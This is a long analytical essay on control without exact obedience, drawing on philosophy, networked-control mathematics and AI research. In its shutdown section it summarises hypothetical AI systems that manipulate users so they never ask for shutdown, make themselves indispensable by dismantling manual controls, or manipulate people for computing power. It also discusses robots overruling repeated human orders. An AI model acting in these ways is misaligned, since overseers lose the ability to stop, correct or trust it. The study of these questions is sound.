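In a poster titled *Control*, Stephen Kearns, a philosopher at Florida State University, gives a more compact formula. An agent S controls a state of affairs A to degree N if and only if S's pro-attitudes (such as wants and intentions) non-deviantly cause A and make A probable to degree N. In his example, a tightrope walker's intention to cross the rope causes him to cross and makes his crossing probable.

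If the rider's intention made her arrival 97 per cent probable and caused it in the ordinary way, she controlled her arrival to degree 0.97. Unlike Shepherd's measure of the control an agent *has*, this measure applies only to states that come about, because S's attitudes have to cause them. On the day the horse bolts home, the rider never arrives, so she doesn't control her arrival to any degree.

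Kearns distinguishes three ways in which control over an object can be greater or smaller. Effectiveness is how reliably the agent produces the result. Fineness is how fine the movements the agent produces are. Extent is how many states of affairs concerning the object the agent controls. Our rider is effective at getting the horse to the village. She has less fineness, because she can't place each hoof, and her extent is limited because she controls the horse's route and pace but not what frightens it. The horse's shying shows a gap in her fineness and extent but hardly reduces her effectiveness over the journey.

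The probability in the formula needs a further condition. If a man wants to roll a six, throws a die and gets one, his wanting a six led him to throw and made a six probable to degree one sixth. But he didn't control the result at all, because his chance of a six would have been the same if he had wanted a five. Similarly, the carter's intention leads him to climb onto the cart and makes his getting home almost certain, but only because the horse was going there. Both men have some control under the formula, and the carter has a great deal. Kearns leaves open how to understand "making probable", and whether control requires the ability to do otherwise. These examples suggest that control *over* something does require that what happens depends on what the controller wants.

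### When the controlee has aims of its own

A contributor to *Closed Loop*, a periodical that treats people as control systems, contrasts controlling a hammer with controlling members of his family. He wants a hammer to do exactly what he intends, and he has no reason to compromise with it. If he treats his daughter, son or wife the same way, he can expect conflict, because they have wants too. None of the formulas so far includes this difference. Shepherd's treats a horse's fear as one more circumstance, like the wind, and Dennett's covers an assistant in the same terms as a car.

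The formulas can still apply to agents with aims, but we have to choose the test circumstances carefully. When the controlee wants what the controller wants, success is weak evidence of control. An employer who tells a workaholic to stay late will succeed every time, and the result will be robust, but it will be robust because he wants to work. Telling him to go home would test her control. A well-selected set of circumstances for measuring control over an agent therefore has to include cases in which its aims conflict with the controller's, such as the puddle in the horse example.

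Unlike wind, some controlees choose when to deviate. A prisoner who has learned the guards' routine will try the door on the one night when nobody is watching. If we estimate the guards' success rate from ordinary nights, the figure will be close to 1, but it won't help us predict what happens on that night.

The controller's information also becomes less trustworthy. Principia Cybernetica Web attributes the asymmetry of control to the different ways the two sides act on each other. The controller can change the controlled system in any way, and can even destroy it, while the controlled system can affect the controller only through what the controller perceives, which limits its effect. This may severely limit a car's effect on its driver. But suppose an assistant would rather not go to Paris, and tells his employer that the flights are full. She cancels the trip and asks him to book a meeting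 at the office instead, which he does. He carries out all and only her instructions, but he has chosen what they will be. To control an agent like this, she needs a source of information that doesn't depend on him. Dennett makes a related point about the person being controlled, arguing that people need to keep their thinking private to prevent others from turning them into puppets.

An agent's aims can help a controller as well as hinder her. The sheep in *Behavioral Control* tries to keep the dog in a certain position relative to a shoot of grass, and the dog uses that aim to steer the sheep, much as an employer uses her assistant's wish to be paid. So an agent can have its own aims and still be under control, though the controller has to take those aims into account.

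### Setting a goal and leaving the means open

People often control capable agents by telling them what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. The forum essay *Control* (tsvibt, 2022) describes this as a kind of delegation. In *criterial* delegation, the controller sets a criterion that the delegate applies when it controls other things, and in *goal* delegation that criterion is a goal. The essay reserves the term "cybernetic control" for criterial delegation by a controller who is also mostly superior to the delegate, with control that is broader and more forceful than the delegate's, among other things. The delegate must still be better at something, or there would be no point in delegating.

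A rider delegates in this way when she asks for a walk and lets the horse find its footing. The horse is much stronger than she is, but she chooses the route, knows the purpose of the journey and can usually hold the horse back. At the puddle, the horse followed its own criterion, which was to get away from shiny things on the ground, and its strength briefly overrode her direction. She recovers her superiority almost at once if the horse only shies, but not if it bolts. Control here depends on the ability to set the criterion and keep the delegate within bounds, rather than on exact execution.

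Giving orders is one of tsvibt's examples of cybernetic control, but making a request of a free person is not, because that person can refuse and the one asking isn't their superior. Nyholm would count some requests as control. His example is a passenger who indirectly controls the direction of a car by telling a willing and able chauffeur where to go. These views are compatible if we separate control of the car from control of the chauffeur. The passenger controls where the car goes as long as the chauffeur is willing to drive her, but she may have no control over whether he stays willing.

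Machines make delegation easier to see. Gentry describes a photographer who switches on a camera's autofocus. The photographer controls the autofocus, which controls the lenses. He doesn't instruct any particular lens movement, and his pictures would be worse if he had to. In Dennett's lecture, he and the philosopher Keith Frankish imagine transferring all of a pilot's control of a drone to the drone itself, step by step, until it is the only agent in control. The order of the steps affects how much control a person keeps. If the drone takes over its flaps, then its speed and then its route, a person who can still change its destination or call it back retains a good deal of control. Once she can do neither, she has none, even if the drone happens to be flying where she would have sent it.

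In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that a machine acting without moment-to-moment instructions is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. First, it must *track* the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, which means that its behaviour responds to those reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Second, someone must be able to *trace* its behaviour to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for what it does.

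Tracking permits some disobedience. Suppose the rider signals her horse to cross a wooden bridge, and it stops because a plank gives under its hoof. The horse disobeys her, but it responds to a reason that she has too. At the puddle, by contrast, it responded to a reflection, which gave her no reason to leave the path. Tracking alone isn't enough for control, because the stranger who secretly does whatever the employer would want also satisfies it. The tracing condition helps exclude this case because it requires someone who knows about the system and answers for it, and the employer doesn't know that the stranger exists.

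### Control in several dimensions

Nyholm treats obedience as one part of control among several. He lists five dimensions: whether the controlled thing tracks the controller's "values, wishes, or instructions", how well the controller understands it, whether she can monitor it, how precisely and easily she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. Someone who has all of these in full, across the widest range of circumstances, has maximum control. People usually have less than that, and several people may share control.

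When the horse shies, the rider loses tracking for two seconds and can't intervene precisely, but she still understands what has happened, can feel what the horse is doing and can soon stop it. When it bolts, she may understand and monitor it perfectly but be unable to do anything. The list describes both cases well, but it has no rule for combining the dimensions. We therefore can't use it to decide whether she has more control over a strong horse she understands or a gentle one she doesn't, and there may be no answer. Even the first dimension can give conflicting results, since the assistant who refused to sell his employer's shares tracked her considered wishes but not her instruction.

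Nyholm mainly asks whether control is good. He thinks that self-control usually is, that complete control over another person is not, and that wanting complete control over a humanlike robot may be objectionable because of what it represents. Chin and colleagues report a reply by Vacek (2023), who suggests that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is desirable. Under the strict definition, which counts anything short of exact obedience as no control, both "limited yet considerable control" and Nyholm's worry about having too much control are contradictory.

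Chin and colleagues question the division into controller and controlee because it hides the setting of goals and presupposes an asymmetry that may not exist. They define control in terms of setting and getting goals. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and the agent must achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it, since the sun would rise anyway, and winning a lottery isn't control, since the winner couldn't do it reliably. An agent in control must also be able to *reset* its goals and have enough capacity to cope with disturbances. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the goals of the parts must agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole.

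Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The rider of the shying horse failed at the lower-level goal of crossing the puddle in a straight line but achieved the higher-level goal of getting to the village. But she could not gain control of a horse bolting for home by deciding that she wanted to go there, because getting there would already be a foregone conclusion.

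But the definition answers a different question from the others. If her horse won't move and she takes the bus, she has set a goal and achieved it, so she is in control of her morning even though she has no control over the horse. Chin and colleagues would accept this, since they want to show how people might keep control of what they care about without direct control over AI systems. Their account explains why control over a thing matters and why losing it sometimes doesn't, but it can't be used to determine who controls the horse.

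### The objection from influence

A defender of the strict definition, which has the advantage of distinguishing control from influence, can object that these accounts count too much as control. If a small success rate is a small degree of control, an advertiser who persuades one shopper in fifty controls every shopper to degree 0.02.

Some of the accounts exclude certain kinds of influence. Kelley's aim condition excludes effects that the agent neither intends nor foresees. If you accidentally knock a steering wheel while waving to a friend, you move the wheel without controlling it. The same condition probably excludes the *Ophiocordyceps* fungus, unless a fungus can represent what it wants an ant to do. Dennett's "whichever" condition excludes an advertiser who can make people somewhat more likely to buy soap but can't get them to do anything else in their range.

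Accounts that allow degrees of control can accept the figure of 0.02 and add a threshold. Kelley says that when we talk about control as something one either has or lacks, we are implicitly referring to a threshold of sufficient control. The advertiser's control over a single shopper falls far below that threshold. But if the advertiser can reliably raise total sales by two per cent whenever it likes, it does control that increase, even though it has only influenced the individual shoppers. These claims are consistent because they concern control over different things.

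A threshold doesn't separate control from strong influence. You might have a friend with such good taste that you see nineteen out of twenty films he recommends. His success rate is 0.95, what you see depends on what he says, and he may well be aiming for you to see those films. But he doesn't control which films you see. If he began recommending films you disliked, you would soon stop listening. His success depends on his usually picking something you'd be glad to see, and it wouldn't continue in cases where your aims and his differed. A measure of control over an agent has to include those cases anyway, so the accounts don't need a separate repair for this objection.

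Some writers instead doubt that anyone controls other people at all. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and should try to shape its conditions instead of commanding it. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions to get reliable results is very close to control. This seems right, because if we call everything short of command "influence", we need another word for the difference between a government that can reliably bring inflation down and one that can't.

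### Exact obedience as an ideal

The defender could also say that exact obedience is perhaps an ideal that real cases of control only approximate. No drawn circle is perfectly round, yet nobody concludes that the definition of a circle is wrong. The rider's horse falls short of exact obedience, a well-trained horse less so, and a steering wheel hardly at all. The looser accounts would then measure how far each case is from the strict definition. Shepherd's scale, with its perfect match and success rate of 1, might suggest this reading.

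If that were true, more exact obedience would always mean more control, other things being equal. It often does, as when a driver can place a car more accurately because the steering wheel has less play, but there are exceptions. A beginner on a horse might steer too late and too sharply, notice, and pull just as hard the other way. If the horse carries out each of these instructions exactly, it will weave from side to side and leave the path. A placid riding-school horse that ignores half of them will keep to the path, which gives the rider more control over where she goes. Similarly, if a passenger on her way to the station tells a taxi driver to take the next left, and that street is closed for roadworks, a perfectly obedient driver will get stuck, while one who takes the following street instead will get her there.

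Even ordinary control devices allow some deviation. Weinberger (2025) argues in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that standard examples of feedback mechanisms do not keep their variables constant, and that people commonly misunderstand these mechanisms as aiming to hold something constant, such as the temperature of a room or a body. A simple thermostat has to let the room cool slightly before it turns on the heating, because the deviation triggers the correction.

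The defender may reply that the beginner and the passenger are giving bad instructions, and that the ideal assumes a controller who always knows what to say. Exact obedience probably would guarantee such a controller the result she wants, but it isn't the only way to do so. A controlee that shared her goals and was as well informed as she was would do the same things. Real controllers can't get closer to this ideal by perfecting obedience alone, because someone who gives poor instructions may lose control as her subordinates follow them more exactly.

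The defender's intuition holds up much better when the controller finds out what the controlee has done and objects. When the employer orders her assistant to sell her shares and he advises against it, she loses no control. If she hears him out, repeats the order and he still refuses, she has lost control of the sale, even if he is right about the shares. The taxi driver who goes round the roadworks without asking has left his passenger in control of her journey. If she then tells him to stop the car and he drives on, she has lost that control, no matter how closely he followed her earlier directions.

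## Mathematical models of control when commands are ignored or distorted

Engineers have calculated how much control remains when some commands are ignored or distorted, so the claim that control can exist without exact obedience doesn't rest only on examples like riders and taxi drivers. In engineering, controlling a quantity means keeping it near a target despite disturbances. The less it strays from the target on average, the better the control. Obedience isn't part of this definition, although a controller who works through someone else clearly needs some.

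### A navigator and a helmsman

Suppose a navigator wants to keep a barge on the centre line of a wide channel. Once a minute she measures how far off the line it is and calls out a correction to the helmsman. Gusts of wind push the barge sideways in the meantime. Let x(t) be its distance from the line at minute t (positive to the right, negative to the left), u(t) the correction that the helmsman makes, and w(t) the push from the wind. Then

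x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The gusts are independent of each other and average zero. Their variance (the average of their squares) is s², so a typical gust has size s, say 10 metres. The barge doesn't drift back to the line by itself, so the pushes add up unless someone corrects them. The navigator always commands a correction of −x(t), which would put the barge back on the line if there were no more wind.

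If the helmsman carries out every command exactly, the old offset disappears and only the latest gust remains, so x(t+1) = w(t) and the variance of x is s². The navigator can't do better, because she can't correct for a gust that hasn't come yet.

Now suppose the helmsman makes only 70 per cent of each correction. Then x(t+1) = 0.3x(t) + w(t). The variance V settles where V = 0.09V + s², so V = s²/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10 s².

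A forgetful helmsman ignores 30 per cent of corrections at random and makes the rest in full. The next offset is just the gust with probability 0.7, and the old offset plus the gust with probability 0.3. If V is the variance of the offset and s² is the variance of the gusts, then V = 0.3V + s², so V = s²/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 s².

Finally, suppose the helmsman is perfectly obedient but the navigator can't see where the barge is, so she writes out all her commands before they set off. Since the barge starts on the line and the gusts average zero, the best plan is to make no corrections. The helmsman follows it exactly, and after 100 minutes the variance is 100 s². A different plan would move the average course but leave the same spread around it.

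| What the helmsman does | Commands carried out exactly | Variance of x | Typical distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out every command | All | s² | 10 m |
| Makes 70% of every correction | None | 1.10 s² | 10.5 m |
| Ignores 30% of commands | 70% | 1.43 s² | 12 m |
| Ignores 90% of commands | 10% | 10 s² | 32 m |
| Carries out a fixed plan, without feedback | All | 100 s² after 100 minutes | 100 m, and growing |

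The timid helmsman never carries out a command exactly, yet the navigator has nearly as much control as possible. The forgetful helmsman carries out most commands exactly but gives her less control than the timid one does. The helmsman with the fixed plan meets both conditions of the strict definition, and would have met them whatever his plan was, but the navigator does far worse with him than with a helmsman who ignores nine commands in ten. These comparisons therefore quantify Dennett's point that control depends on feedback.

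### Disobedience that the controller can allow for

If the navigator discovers that the timid helmsman always makes 70 per cent of a correction, she can compensate by commanding 10 metres when she wants the barge to move 7. The variance then falls to s², and she has as much control as if he obeyed every command, even though he still disobeys them all.

The same adjustment makes control worse with the forgetful helmsman. If she scales up her commands so that his corrections are right on average, the barge overshoots when he listens and stays put when he doesn't, and the variance rises from 1.43 s² to 1.75 s². If she doubles her commands, the variance grows without limit, because the barge stays where it is when he doesn't listen and ends up equally far on the other side of the line when he does.

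*When expectation fails* (Trodden and Li, 2026) examines a more serious version of this mistake. It studies controllers that must keep a system within limits while some commands get lost, and that plan as if every command were partly delivered. No actual run of the system follows this average, because each command is either delivered or lost. Suppose that on a calm day the barge is 7 metres to the right of the line and must be within 2 metres of it by the next minute to pass through a gate. If 70 per cent of commands get through, an order to move 10 metres left puts the barge exactly on the line on average. But the barge actually ends up either 3 metres to the left or 7 metres to the right, and misses the gate every time. An order to move 7 metres left, which ignores the possibility of disobedience, succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

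Trodden and Li prove that a controller that plans with averages may certify a position as safe when the system is certain to leave the safe region at the next step. If a controller instead plans as if every command will get through, the probability that the system stays in that controller's own safe region at the next step is at least the share of commands delivered. "He does 70 per cent of what I say" can therefore describe a subordinate who carries out 70 per cent of commands in full or one who carries out every command at 70 per cent strength. A controller who mistakes the first for the second may do worse than one who assumes full obedience.

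Missing observations can reduce control as much as ignored commands do. Suppose the helmsman carries out every command exactly, but fog hides the barge's position from the navigator in 30 per cent of minutes, at random. When she can see, she cancels the offset. When she can't, her best guess is that the barge is on the line, since she has corrected every offset she knew about and the gusts average zero. She therefore commands nothing. The equation is the same as for the forgetful helmsman, and the variance is again 1.43 s². The fixed plan is the case in which fog hides the position in every minute. The strict definition takes account of ignored commands but not of missing observations.

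### How much disobedience is too much

The barge stays where the wind leaves it, but many things get further off course by themselves. A broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans. Suppose, then, that a current runs outwards from the centre line and multiplies any offset by a factor a, greater than 1, each minute:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The navigator now commands −a x(t), which cancels the offset if the helmsman obeys. If he ignores a share q of her commands at random, the variance follows V(t+1) = q a² V(t) + s². It settles at s²/(1 − q a²) if q is below 1/a², and otherwise grows without limit. For a = 1.5, this threshold is about 44 per cent. The variance settles at ten times its value under perfect obedience if he ignores 40 per cent of her commands, but grows without limit if he ignores 45 per cent.

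This limit comes from research on networked control, in which commands travel over a communication network that sometimes loses them. In *Foundations of Control and Estimation over Lossy Networks*, Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues show that with one unstable quantity, the share of commands that get through has to exceed 1 − 1/a². For a = 1.1 this is about 17 per cent, so the controller can tolerate losing more than four commands in five. They also describe a two-link robot arm that balances upright, with a motor at only one of its joints and a new command every five milliseconds. Their formula for systems like this implies that the arm could miss roughly five commands in six before the variance became unbounded, provided that enough measurements got through.

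How much disobedience control can tolerate depends on how the controlee disobeys. If a helmsman leaves out the same share of every correction, the variance stays bounded as long as that share is below 1/a, which is 67 per cent for a = 1.5. At 60 per cent, the variance settles at about 5.3 s². If he instead ignores 60 per cent of the commands altogether, it grows without limit.

It also matters what the machine does when no command arrives. In the model of Schenato and colleagues, it does nothing. It could repeat the previous command instead, but their simulations suggest that this works less well. *Networked Control Systems*, by Hespanha and Mesquita, describes a better arrangement in which each message also contains commands for the next few steps, and the machine uses these if later messages don't arrive. Human controllers do much the same when they leave standing instructions. Hespanha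 and Mesquita also give the corresponding limit for when measurements are lost on the way to the controller. The probability of a loss times a² has to be below 1.

Finally, the controller benefits from knowing which commands failed. Schenato and colleagues compare networks that acknowledge each delivered command with networks that don't. Without acknowledgements, the controller can tolerate fewer lost commands, and the best commands are harder to calculate, unless she can measure the system's state perfectly every time and so work out what happened. A helmsman who reports the orders he missed therefore gives the navigator more control than one who misses just as many but doesn't report them.

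### What the limit leaves out

A barge just past the 1/a² limit often looks well controlled, so the limit doesn't necessarily mark the point at which control ends. Suppose a = 1.5 and the helmsman ignores half his commands. Whenever he obeys, he cancels the whole offset, so half the time the barge is exactly where perfect obedience would have put it. The variance grows because of rare runs of disobedience. About once in a thousand tries, he ignores ten commands in a row, and the original offset grows to 58 times its size.

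*Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses* (2016) distinguishes two standards of control. Keeping the average squared deviation bounded is stricter than making the deviation die away with probability one, and a system can fail the first standard while meeting the second. Which standard matters depends on what a large deviation would do. The navigator may tolerate a rare large deviation in a channel with soft banks but not in one with a weir, where even a bounded average may not be enough because it doesn't rule out large deviations.

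The losses in these formulas are also random, but a hostile helmsman would choose when to ignore commands, like the prisoner who has learned the guards' routine. With a = 1.5, he could ignore 44 of every hundred commands, which is just within the limit, and ignore all 44 in a row. Unless the barge hit the bank first, its initial offset would then grow by a factor of more than fifty million.

A controller who overestimates the controlee's obedience may lose control even when losses are below the limit. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control for LQR with Unknown Packet Loss Rate*, give an example with a = 1.5 in which 40 per cent of commands get lost. The controller tries to keep both the deviations and its own corrections small. Because it assumes that nothing gets lost, it commands corrections of about 1.09x, where full cancellation would take 1.5x. This would be enough with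 perfect obedience, but with the losses the average squared deviation grows by about 0.2 per cent at each step, even without new disturbances. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a controller who *overestimates* the losses, but still believes them to be below the limit, keeps the system stable, though with more effort than necessary. So two navigators with the same helmsman may differ in whether they have control, because one of them overestimates his obedience.

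### Limits that apply even under perfect obedience

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Its simplest form applies when a controller has R possible responses to D possible disturbances, and different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any given response. The controller then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. If a river can push the barge in twelve different ways and the navigator has only three commands, at least four outcomes remain possible, however faithfully the helmsman obeys her.

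This is a problem for the "only" condition. If a controlee does nothing without an instruction, all the variety has to come from the controller's instructions. A helmsman who makes small corrections on his own adds responses that the navigator doesn't have to think of, and so may give her a steadier course than her three commands alone could.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd derived a related limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measure uncertainty about a system in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A controller that uses feedback can remove more uncertainty than the best controller without it, but the extra amount can't exceed the information the controller has about the system's state. Suppose a barge is equally likely to be in any of eight lanes, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the navigator can order it to move any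 number of lanes sideways. If she gives an order without knowing anything about which lane it is in, eight positions are still possible afterward. If she knows only whether it is in the left four lanes or the right four, which is one bit, she can order it four lanes to the left whenever it is on the right, leaving four possible lanes. Exact obedience can't reduce that number further, because she doesn't know which order to give.

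### A logic of who can settle what

The models so far have one controller, but logicians have also modelled groups of agents, each able to settle some questions and not others. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) divides a set of true-or-false variables among the agents, and only a variable's owner can set it. An agent has the power to bring about a statement if it can make the statement true by setting its own variables while the other variables stay the same.

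In this logic, controlling a statement requires being able to make it true and being able to make it false, so nobody controls a statement that is true whatever they do. If Anna has the switch for the heating, she controls whether the heating is on, but she doesn't control the statement "the heating is on or off". Similarly, a man who orders the tide to go out doesn't control it, because it would go out without his order. This requirement agrees with Dennett's definition.

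Control can also depend on what other people are doing. Suppose Anna operates the heating, Ben operates the window, and the room is warm only if the heating is on and the window is shut. Anna controls whether the room is warm only while the window is shut, because she can't make it warm with the window open. Ben can therefore end her control by opening the window, without either of them giving or disobeying an instruction.

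Van der Hoek and colleagues add a way for an agent to give some of its variables to another, perhaps one at a time until the other can do a certain job. They call this "second-order control", meaning control over what other agents can control. An example is a manager who gives her deputy the keys and the budget without telling him what to do with them.

The model simplifies delegation a good deal, though. Since each variable has a single owner, Anna no longer controls the heating once she gives Ben the switch, and only Ben can give it back. People who delegate usually keep a right to take back control. An extra variable could represent that right, but the basic transfer doesn't include it. Variables also always take the value their owner chooses, so the logic shows who has power over what, but not how an agent with power over another person gets that person to act as she wishes.

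### A single instruction that has to work

Carey and Everitt study a case in which disobedience matters more than usual, because the instruction is to shut down. An AI system acts, a person then decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the system either does so or carries on. The person's utility, U, measures how well things turn out for her, with zero as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt call the system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

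- **Obedience.** If the person asks it to shut down, it does so with a probability of 1. This covers requests that she might have made as well as those she does make.
- **Vigilance.** The system ensures that the person asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be worse off if it carries on than if it shuts down. She may also ask when she doesn't need to.
- **Caution.** The expected value of U if the system shuts down is at least zero.

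They prove that the expected value of U is then never negative. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant person asks the system to shut down, and an obedient system does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good. The person therefore does at least as well overall as if the system always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would leave her no worse off than the neutral level.

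Obedience alone doesn't guarantee any of this. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to make conversations last as long as possible. It could truthfully promise to shut down on request, then steer every conversation so that the user never asked. Like the navigator in the fog, the user would have a perfectly obedient controlee but wouldn't know when to give the order.

The system could also make itself indispensable. For example, it might take over the pumps in a mine and dismantle the manual controls. It would still shut down if the miners told it to, but then they would drown. A vigilant person therefore doesn't ask it to shut down, however much she regrets letting it in. The caution condition excludes this case.

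Shutdown instructability makes the strict definition's "all" condition extremely strict for one privileged instruction and drops the "only" condition, so the system can do many things nobody told it to do. It could even manipulate people in other matters, as long as it also did enough good. Carey and Everitt mention a system that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

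They also consider "shutdown alignment", in which a system works out what the person wants and stops whenever stopping is best for her, without necessarily following her request. A manipulative chatbot could meet this condition by confusing its user so badly that she always asked for the wrong thing, then doing the opposite of what she asked. This would serve her well while her wants stayed the same. But if she changed her mind and simply wanted it to obey, it would still do the opposite, and she would be worse off than if it had shut down. The system's obedience and her own vigilance together protect her against such changes of mind, provided that the changes don't make her less vigilant.

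Carey and Everitt argue that nothing weaker would guarantee this protection. If the system might disobey even in circumstances that never arise, some possible change in what the person wants would leave her worse off because she couldn't stop it. This is probably the best mathematical support for insisting on exact obedience, but the proof assumes that a single failure could be arbitrarily harmful. If the harm from each failure is limited, rare failures do limited harm overall, and if the person can repeat her request, a failure may delay her by only a few seconds. Exact obedience is worth insisting on where one missed instruction could be disastrous and there is no second chance, as on the rider's cliff path, but the argument doesn't justify requiring it for every instruction.

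### When an obedient machine serves a person worse

Carey and Everitt's vigilant person knows when to say "stop", but real people sometimes give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how a robot should respond to such orders. In the paper's model, a person knows what she values and a robot doesn't. In each round, she orders one of several actions, and the robot either takes that action or chooses another. Both aim for a result that is good by her standards. Each action has features, such as its cost or speed, and her values are the weights she puts on those features.

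A blindly obedient robot always does what the human orders. Another robot treats her orders as evidence about her values, estimates the weights she places on them, and takes whichever action looks best. Milli and colleagues define a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it takes the action she ordered, and its *autonomy advantage* as how much better she does on average than if it had simply obeyed. The advantage is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can do better than a blindly obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying.

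"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is perfectly rational, meaning that she always orders the action that is best for her. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot uses her earlier orders to correct them. In the long run it learns her values and follows her orders only when they are right. A more erratic person eventually gains more from these corrections, but the robot takes longer to learn her values because her orders are less reliable evidence.

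This result depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Suppose a robot that books train tickets assumes people care only about high speed and low prices. Its owner orders a slow, expensive train because the line runs along the coast. No weights on speed and price could make that train the best choice, so whenever she orders it, the robot treats her order as a mistake and books the express.

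Milli and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulations. When the robot's model lacked features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. When the model contained irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model and still did better than blind obedience. So it is safer for the robot to consider too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

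They also suggest a test for missing features. A standard method of estimating the person's values nearly always leads the robot to follow her very first order, because a single order is easy to explain. The robot can obey for the first ten rounds and check whether its model could have explained each order taken alone. If the model often fails, it probably leaves out something she cares about, and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this improved the performance of the robot with missing features and did not worsen that of the robot with a correct model.

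Milli and colleagues recommend that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their result concerns how well the robot serves the person, which is different from how much she controls it. Like the employer whose assistant won't sell her shares, the person in this model has no way to insist. If the robot overrules her and she repeats the order, the repetition only gives it more evidence about her values, and it may overrule her again.

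### What the models take as given

All these results assume that the controller's target is already settled. The navigator's target is the centre line, and the variance measures how well she keeps to it. She can have a variance of s² even if the barge is in the wrong channel. The equation would also be the same if she had chosen her target carelessly, or if the barge's owners disagreed about where it should go.

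The models of people and machines assume that a person's values are fixed. Milli and colleagues give the person fixed weights that the robot can discover. Carey and Everitt define vigilance and caution in terms of the person's true utility, but point out that designers who knew that utility could build a system to maximise it and would need instructions much less. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or rewarding a system for keeping its effects small and reversible. Models with fixed values leave out the fact that people often find out what they want by seeing what they get.

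The models also make commands much simpler than they usually are. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) includes conflicting orders and the ambiguity of human language among its reasons for doubting that people should want a machine that follows orders precisely. Neither can arise on the barge, where a command is a number and the helmsman either makes the correction or doesn't. He never takes "seven metres left" to mean his own left when he is facing the stern, or forgets halfway through what he was doing. A controlee who misunderstands an order may fail to carry it out even though he hasn't ignored it.

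## Animals, children and other agents too limited to follow every instruction

Suppose a father tells his three-year-old daughter to put on her shoes, fetch her coat and wait by the door. She puts one shoe on the wrong foot, then stops on the way to her coat to play with a toy. He puts her shoes and coat on for her, and they leave the house four minutes late. He got her out of the house, as he had decided to, but by the strict definition he had no control over her because she finished none of the three tasks.

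The daughter is a limited agent, meaning that her memory, understanding, attention or skill falls short of what her instructions demand. Dogs and most tired adults are limited agents too. The strict definition produces an odd ranking, with the lamp and its on-off switch at the top. A newborn baby meets the "all" condition only because nobody gives her instructions, and she breaks the "only" condition whenever she cries. The three-year-old breaks both. Judging by the "all" condition alone, parents lose control of a child when she begins to understand what they say, because they then start giving her instructions she can fail to follow.

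### Why instructions fail

A limited agent may misunderstand an instruction, forget it, lack the skill to follow it, get distracted, or face a conflicting instruction. The controller needs to know which has happened, because these problems have different remedies.

A dog that knows "off" may not know that the command applies to the new sofa and not to the old one, and repeating it more loudly won't help. Forgetting is different, because the agent understood the instruction and could have carried it out. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises the psychology of short-term memory. George Miller's well-known estimate was that people hold about seven meaningful units at once, and Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four. Someone who hears ten errands read out once will therefore probably forget several. A written list solves the memory problem without making the person more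 obedient.

A list or a reminder won't help a child who understands "tie your laces" but can't do it. She needs practice, or shoes without laces. A distracted agent already has the skill. A dog that always comes when called in the kitchen may not come in a park full of squirrels, where its owner can keep it on a lead. When instructions conflict, the fault lies with the controller, or with two controllers who haven't talked to each other. If one parent calls "come here" while the other calls "stay there", even an able and willing child must disobey one of them.

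Experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, help separate these causes because researchers can change one thing at a time and check thousands of responses automatically. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test in which requirements piled up over a conversation of up to twenty turns. The share that the models met fell from 81 to 64 per cent. It rose by about 22 percentage points when the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end, so many of the failures came from losing track of the requirements rather than being unable to meet them. Kutomanov also describes a 2026 experiment in which Mittal tested something like distraction by giving models rules about the form of an answer together with a demanding task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance with the rules fell by 2 to 21 per cent, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell.

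Near misses are a sign that an agent lacks the skill to follow an instruction. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave each response a partial score as well as a pass or fail. A text of 48 words fails an instruction to write exactly 50, but scores about 0.96. A high partial score with a low pass rate suggests that the model understood the instruction but couldn't fully carry it out. The instructions with this pattern were mostly ones that a model has to keep track of throughout the text, and performance on them fell fastest as Vasileva added other instructions.

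Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, studied conflicts between instructions by combining 22 instructions at random. They tested all 231 possible pairs and found 15 that no writer could satisfy, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". In one case, a model given eight instructions followed the one to answer in JSON, a strict data format, which made four of the others impossible to obey, including one that asked for a type of heading JSON doesn't allow.

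Anand and Chattaraj report that three models followed about 96 per cent of instructions given one at a time, but only 20 to 60 per cent when given twenty at once. These figures overstate the models' limits. About four in five random draws of twenty instructions from the 22 will contain both of the conflicting word limits just mentioned, so even an ideal writer would fail. Under the strict definition, an ideal writer with impossible instructions is classed the same as a poor writer with reasonable ones.

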